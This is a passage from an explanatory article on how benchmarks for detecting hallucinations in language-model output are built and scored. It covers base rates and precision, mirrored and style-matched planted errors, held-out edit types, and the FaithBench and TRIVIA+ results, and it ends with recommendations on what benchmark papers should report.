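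Obeysekara and Jayatilleke then ran the first detector on eight systems' real translations of 1,485 sentences. It flagged 433 translations by the weakest system, OPUS-MT, and only 51 and 70 by the two versions of NLLB, the strongest. A false-alarm rate of 4.5% would produce about 67 flags per system, so the flags on NLLB's output could all be false alarms. Most of the flags on OPUS-MT's output probably have some other cause, but it may not be hallucination, since the detector also tends to flag synonyms.

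### When errors are rare

The NLLB figures are an example of a problem that would remain even if an evaluator's skill carried over perfectly. Benchmarks of planted errors are often half hallucinated, and ordinary output usually isn't. Let π be the share of texts that contain an error, r the share of those that the evaluator catches and f the share of clean texts that it wrongly flags. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

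precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of summaries that contain an error and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 500 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, it catches 450 and raises 50 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90%. If only 50 contain an error, it catches 45 and raises 95 false alarms, so its precision drops to 45 / 140, or 32%. Its balanced accuracy is 90% in both cases.

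The next table shows the formula's results for the evaluators that Lin and colleagues tested on authentic reviews. The last column is the share of reviews in which the experts found an error.

| Evaluator | Precision if 50% have errors | If 5% have errors | If 1.7% have errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example (catches 90%, wrongly flags 10%) | 90% | 32% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on planted errors | 82% | 19% | 7% |
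| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 76% | 14% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | over 99% | 94% | 85% |

The trained Qwen3-32B and Claude Opus 4.7 both look usable on balanced data. At the real error rate, 1 in 14 of the reviews that Qwen flags contains an error, compared with 17 of the 20 that Claude flags. Nearly all of this difference comes from false alarms, which a balanced test hardly penalises.

The translation detector's flags would also be less reliable on real translations. On its balanced test set, 94.9% of its flags were correct. If 5% of real translations contained an error and the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 49% of its flags would be correct. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke warn that thresholds tuned on balanced data lead it to flag too much real output.

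For at least half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate f can be at most πr / (1 − π). If 5% of texts contain errors and the evaluator catches 90% of them, that limit is 4.7% of clean texts. One remedy is a stricter threshold. If an evaluator's probabilities are accurate on balanced data, a text that it rates 90% likely to be hallucinated has odds of 9 to 1. Where only 5% of texts contain errors, those odds shrink by a factor of 19, to about 1 to 2, and the true probability is 32%. Flagging only texts that are more likely wrong than right would require a threshold of 95% on the evaluator's original scale. This would reduce false alarms but miss more errors.

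Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to the flagged texts. Lin and colleagues propose their detector as a first filter. An editor would then have to check 272 reviews instead of 1,161, and the 272 would include all 20 known errors. Using the detector to reject every flagged review automatically would throw out 252 sound ones.

Error rates range from 86% for Llama-2-7B's business descriptions to 1.7% for the peer reviews, but for any given task they tend to fall as models improve. *OptArgus* (2026) collected natural errors from 13 models that turn written problems into mathematical ones. It left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro because they would have made too few mistakes on its 484 problems to study. An evaluator whose false-alarm rate stays the same will therefore become less precise as the models it checks improve.

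## Designs that make patterns less useful

Adding the missing description to the article tests whether an evaluator uses the evidence. Builders can apply the same principle to a whole benchmark by pairing each summary with two articles, one that fully supports it and one that doesn't. The same summary is then labeled clean in one pair and hallucinated in the other, so no pattern in the summary alone can reveal its label.

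### The same edit in every class

A builder could turn the Belfast example into three examples, one for each class:

| The article's description of Belfast | The summary's description | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "a city of the United Kingdom" | "a city of the United Kingdom" | No hallucination |
| None | "a city of the United Kingdom" | Factual hallucination |
| None | "a city in America" | Non-factual hallucination |

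Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of each. The rule that looks only for a description after a name scored 2/3 when clean summaries had no descriptions. Now every summary has one, so the rule never answers "clean" and still has to flip a coin between the two kinds of hallucination:

accuracy = (0 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 1/3

That is the same as guessing.

An evaluator that knows where Belfast is can still do better than this without the article. It can recognise every false description and guess between the other two classes, for an accuracy of (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 2/3. That uses legitimate knowledge of the world, but it doesn't check faithfulness. The first two rows test faithfulness alone, because their summaries are identical. A builder should report accuracy on those two classes separately, because an evaluator that ignores the article can't beat 50% on them.

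Some cues could survive the change:

- **Copied wording.** If the clean summary repeats the article's description exactly, a program that searches for the phrase can pass it. Wording the article's version differently, for example as "the British city of Belfast", makes this harder.
- **Length.** True descriptions may be longer than false ones, as they are in FHSumBench.
- **Absurdity.** A random description might call a city a singer. Drawing false descriptions from other cities would prevent that.
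- **The kind of name.** News articles explain who people are more often than where cities are. If the builder relied on descriptions already in the articles, most clean examples would describe people, and the kind of name would predict the label.
- **Edits to the article.** Inserting descriptions into articles avoids the previous problem, but then only the clean examples have an edited article. The builder could insert an unrelated description into the other articles too.

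The evidence for mirrored edits comes from other tasks. The blind classifier failed on DPR, and *Judging Against the Reference* found a gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 by changing the references as well as the answers.

Mirroring makes the clean examples less natural, since most clean summaries don't have a description added after a name. An evaluator might flag an awkward insertion that would never appear in real use, so the builder also needs a set of unedited clean summaries to measure false alarms on ordinary text.

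### Rewriting the clean text too

When a language model writes only the false examples, its style can reveal the label. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Perturbation-Based Synthetic Data Generation in System Responses*, Zhang, Gangal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite each chatbot reply twice, once to make it faithful and once to add a hallucination. They used chatbot replies instead of human-written ones and didn't specify what kinds of error to add.

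They trained a detector with 223 million parameters on the rewrites, then tested it on 312 unedited chatbot replies labelled by crowd workers. The table compares this detector with others of the same design trained on different data.

| Training data | Macro F1 on natural errors |
|---|---|
| Both classes rewritten | 0.762 |
| Hallucinations rewritten, original replies used as the clean class | 0.683 |
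| Human-written replies and HaluEval's false ones | 0.702 |
| Human-written replies and versions with altered entities (FADE) | 0.625 |

Rewriting both classes worked best, but matching the style may not be the only reason. When people checked 100 of the chatbot's original replies, they judged only 41 to be faithful. Rewriting raised that to 51, so the clean class also had somewhat better labels. On BEGIN, a second set of conversations with three classes, the method scored 0.473, only slightly above the best earlier method's 0.459.

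The rewrites also had a more realistic mix of errors than FADE. The most common error in the chatbot's real hallucinations was adding an attribute to a person or thing, much as FHSumBench's descriptions do. This type made up 54% of the real errors and 53% of the rewritten ones, but only 16% of those in FADE, where most errors introduced a new entity. However, 31% of the real errors fitted none of the five specific types that Zhang and colleagues defined, compared with 5% of the rewritten ones.

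A synthetic example cost $0.008, against $0.20 for a human label, but 49% of the "faithful" rewrites still contained a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they use the data only for training. The labels would be too unreliable for a test set. Because 5% of the "hallucinated" rewrites were faithful, an evaluator that judged every reply correctly would have a balanced accuracy of only (51% + 95%) / 2, or 73%.

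### Matching the style of the clean text

Another way to reduce differences in style is to leave the clean text unchanged and make the false text imitate it. Xie, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection*, had a language model read clean replies in batches and list features of their style, such as length and tone. The model then merged the lists into a short set of guidelines. Given these guidelines and a description of the error to make, a generator wrote three false replies and scored them to select the best.

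The guidelines brought the false replies 7% to 12% closer to the clean ones, averaged across three measures of distance between texts. Detectors trained on the style-matched replies had a higher average F1 on other sets of conversations than detectors trained on replies written without the guidelines (0.867 compared with 0.824). But they scored lower on replies by other generators (0.846 compared with 0.867).

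The F1 scores are hard to interpret because each dataset has three false replies for every clean one. If the test sets have the same ratio and F1 refers to the hallucinated class, flagging every reply would score

2 × 0.75 × 1 / (0.75 + 1) = 0.86

which is slightly more than the style-matched detectors achieved on other generators. And all these tests use planted errors, so they don't show whether style matching helps with natural ones. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that performance in real use may differ.

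Smaller edits leave less room for differences in style. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of language model answers based on the output of software tools, makes one defined change to the answer or the tool output instead of asking a model for a whole false answer. It also creates errors by deleting fields from the tool output before a model reads it. The model then tends to invent the missing values, so it writes the false text itself.

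### Plausible replacements

Some planted errors are so implausible that a detector can catch them without checking facts. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) tested detectors that compare an answer's general meaning with its source's. The detectors separated true from false perfectly when the false answers were made by swapping answers between unrelated questions. On HaluEval, whose false answers stay on topic, they also flagged every faithful answer. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's errors on request, so the results compare implausible planted errors with plausible ones, although the paper treats HaluEval's errors as real.

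But making false answers plausible doesn't by itself remove patterns. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HaluEval's question-answering data, and it reached an F1 of 0.996 on new examples from the same set, even though another kind of detector had failed on these false answers.

Builders can make replacements more plausible by changing the generator's instructions. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) worked on models that fill gaps in a programmer's code. They had stronger models write wrong versions of the missing code, for example with a call to a function that doesn't exist. With an early prompt, the generators sometimes chose names beginning with "Fake" or "Bogus". A model trained to avoid the wrong code could learn to avoid only those words, so the researchers told the generators to keep new names plausible.

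To measure plausibility, they showed each wrong version to three other language models and recorded the share that accepted it as correct, which they call the "fool rate". They then trained a model on 5,000 examples from each of three difficulty levels and tested how often it filled gaps exactly as the programmer had. It did so 32.7% of the time after training on the easiest examples, 37.4% after the middle group and 37.7% after the hardest.

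This is weak evidence that plausible errors make better training data for detectors. The models trained only on the correct code, and the wrong versions served only to sort the gaps by difficulty. All three models also did worse than the same model before training, which scored 42.9%. With about 16,600 examples per group, the difference between the groups fell below one point.

Training on the full set of about 100,000 examples, again using only the correct code, raised the score to 61.7%. One training method that also used the wrong versions reached 62.4%, so they added very little.

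More plausible replacements are also more likely to be labeled wrongly. A function called "Bogus" almost certainly doesn't exist, but one with a sensible name might exist elsewhere in the project. Erfanian and colleagues don't run the code to check. Benchmark builders who let a language model suggest replacement names for news text face the same risk.

### Removing clues elsewhere in the text

An evaluator can still spot a plausible replacement if the correct version appears elsewhere in the text. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, addressed this in LePhantomCite, a benchmark for finding false citations in legal briefs. When they invented a citation or paired a citation with the wrong case name, they made the same change throughout the brief, so an evaluator couldn't find the error by comparing two mentions of the same case.

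Consistent replacement works better for citations than for names in news stories. Changing every "Chicago" to "Amritsar" also changed the name of a baseball team, but a citation such as "15 F.3d 1338" always refers to the same place in the same law report.

The benchmark has 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, half of which contain planted errors, and 300 statements by language models about what courts decided. Liu and colleagues chose older briefs so the clean excerpts would be unlikely to contain AI-written text. On the test set, GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Opus 4.8 in a different search system found 62.8% of them, and 76.1% of its flags were correct.

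Even without search tools, GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors. It may have remembered many of the cases, and some planted citations may have looked wrong. Liu and colleagues say they changed volume and page numbers to implausible values. In their example, a citation to US Supreme Court decisions becomes one to volume 446 of a California series. A volume number within the range of the original series would test the search more fairly.

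The agents also found more than ten genuine citation mistakes in the original briefs. Unless the builders correct the labels, an evaluator that flags one of these mistakes will be marked as raising a false alarm. Liu and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real filings and recommend adding natural examples.

### Holding out an edit type or a generator

Even a carefully balanced benchmark may contain patterns its builders never thought of. They can look for such patterns by leaving one kind of edit out of the training data and testing on it. Xie and colleagues did this with three kinds of false reply: nonsensical replies, irrelevant replies, and replies with a wrong name or other entity. The table shows F1 on the entity errors.

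| Conversations | Entity errors in training | No entity errors in training | No entity errors, but several generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDialKG | 0.858 | 0.451 | 0.762 |
| ReDial | 0.849 | 0.719 | 0.773 |
| SalesBot | 0.932 | 0.751 | 0.822 |

Leaving entity errors out of training cut F1 by almost half in the worst case, to 0.451. If the classes in that test were the same size and the detectors raised few false alarms, they would have caught only about 29% of the entity errors. Leaving out either nonsensical or irrelevant replies lowered F1 by at most 0.024. These two kinds probably resemble each other, so training on one prepares a detector for the other.

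Xie and colleagues describe the average drop as small, but the average hides the result for the error type closest to an entity swap. Benchmark papers should therefore report results for each held-out error type separately.

Training detectors on a mix of false replies from several language models recovered much of the loss, even though the amount of training data stayed the same. This suggests that detectors trained on one generator had partly learned patterns specific to that generator's replies. Alternatively, the mixed data may have contained more varied mistakes.

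Holding out a generator is easier, since the builder only has to run the same instructions through another model, but it is a weaker test because patterns caused by the instructions remain. In such a test, the F1 scores of Lin and colleagues' detectors changed by 1 to 2 points on average in one task and generally by no more than 5 in another. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, detectors averaged 0.938 on replies by the model that wrote their training data and 0.846 on replies by other models. Training on several generators raised the average on other models' replies to 0.878.

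A detector may score low on a held-out edit because it relied on patterns in the other edits, or because it never learned to check names. Either way, its score on familiar edits is a poor predictor of how well it will detect errors it hasn't seen.

### FaithBench and the effect of choosing hard cases

None of these designs can show how well an evaluator will handle natural errors, so a benchmark also needs a human-labelled set. The way the builders choose examples for that set can affect the scores as much as the evaluators do.

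*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) contains 660 summaries, produced by ten language models that each summarized the same 66 passages. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked unsupported phrases as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". A benign addition is one a reader would accept, such as the first name "Joe" when the passage mentions only "President Biden". The description "a city of the United Kingdom" would probably be benign too. Because benign additions have their own label, a publisher that welcomes true background and a hospital that doesn't want it can both use the data.

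Twelve detectors had balanced accuracies between 44.9% and 57.7%. Even the three versions of MiniCheck, which had done well on ten other collections of human-labelled errors, scored 50.5% to 55.0%.

These low scores are partly a result of how Bao and colleagues chose the passages. To make the best use of the annotators' time, they kept passages where five detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries, so some detectors must have been wrong about each of those summaries.

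A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each of five detectors is right 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. They will split three to two on about a quarter of all summaries. The majority is right in 80% of these splits, so a detector's average accuracy on them is

0.8 × 3/5 + 0.2 × 2/5 = 56%

Five good detectors would look barely better than guessing. The calculation doesn't give the exact size of the effect, because real detectors tend to make the same mistakes and Bao and colleagues didn't require a three-to-two split. They warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries. Some of the passages are unusual because their original builders combined facts about two unrelated people to trick the models.

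Later evaluators have done much better on FaithBench. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, using FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge human-annotated examples. GPT-4o reached 79.5% with the same method, up from 56.3% in the original test, so much of the improvement must come from the prompt rather than from newer models.

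### TRIVIA+ and the effect of the error rate

Chen and colleagues selected questions for TRIVIA+ with a word-overlap filter and no detector, so the selection didn't directly disadvantage any detector. The dataset has 3,224 answers by three language models to questions from five sources, with supporting texts of up to 94,000 characters. Annotators judged each sentence, and an answer counted as unfaithful if any sentence was unsupported. Agreement between annotators was moderate (κ = 0.46).

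Six detectors had F1 scores between 0.61 and 0.69 on TRIVIA+, while the same kinds of detector all scored above 0.8 on HaluEval. Chen and colleagues conclude that planted errors are much easier to detect. But half of HaluEval's answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+ and about 18% in the RAGTruth test data, and F1 falls when errors are rarer. Balanced accuracy, calculated from their published figures, removes that effect:

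| Detector | HaluEval (planted) | RAGTruth (natural) | TRIVIA+ (natural) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 82% | 83% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on each benchmark | 99.6% | 81% | 74% |

The prompted judge did about as well on RAGTruth's natural errors as on HaluEval's planted ones. The trained detector did 19 to 26 points worse on natural errors, as one would expect if HaluEval contains patterns that detectors learn only through training. Differences in the amount of training data and the quality of the labels may also contribute. SelfCheckGPT, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.91 on HaluEval and only about 0.59 on RAGTruth, so training isn't the only factor.

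The trained detector's scores are somewhat optimistic throughout, since Chen and colleagues chose its threshold on the test data.

In TRIVIA+, the hallucination rate varies with the source of the question. Half of the answers to questions from DROP, which requires reasoning such as arithmetic over a passage, are hallucinated, compared with between 14% and 32% for each of the other four sources. A rule that flagged every DROP answer and nothing else would catch 60% of the hallucinations and wrongly flag 32% of the faithful answers, for a balanced accuracy of 64%. As with RAGTruth's business descriptions, the pattern comes from combining tasks with different error rates, and reporting results for each source would reveal it.

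Natural test sets also need replacing as models change. Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5-based detector on four collections. Its F1 fell from 0.780 on output from 2020 to 0.130 on a late-2023 collection that included output from GPT-4. Newer models' errors may be subtler, but they are probably also rarer, and that alone would lower F1.

### What a benchmark paper should report

Chen and colleagues list seven desirable properties of a benchmark, including natural errors, human-checked labels and a variety of models and subjects. The list has no test for patterns, which even natural data can contain. A more complete account would report:

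- **Label errors in each class.** People should check samples of both the edited and the clean text, since the two can have very different error rates.
- **Simple baselines.** These include always giving the most common answer, a classifier trained without the evidence, and measures such as length and overlap with the source.
- **Detection and false alarms separately.** In *C2-Faith* (2026), which plants errors in chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most errors, 94.7%, but also flagged 29.6% of correct steps. It came last of three judges once the false alarms were subtracted.
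- **Results for each edit type, generator and source.** At least one edit type should be absent from the training data.
- **Results for the same evaluators on natural errors.** The paper should state how its authors selected the examples, how well the annotators agreed, what share of the examples contains an error, and which models wrote them and when.
- **How the authors set thresholds.** They should do so on data that is not part of the test.
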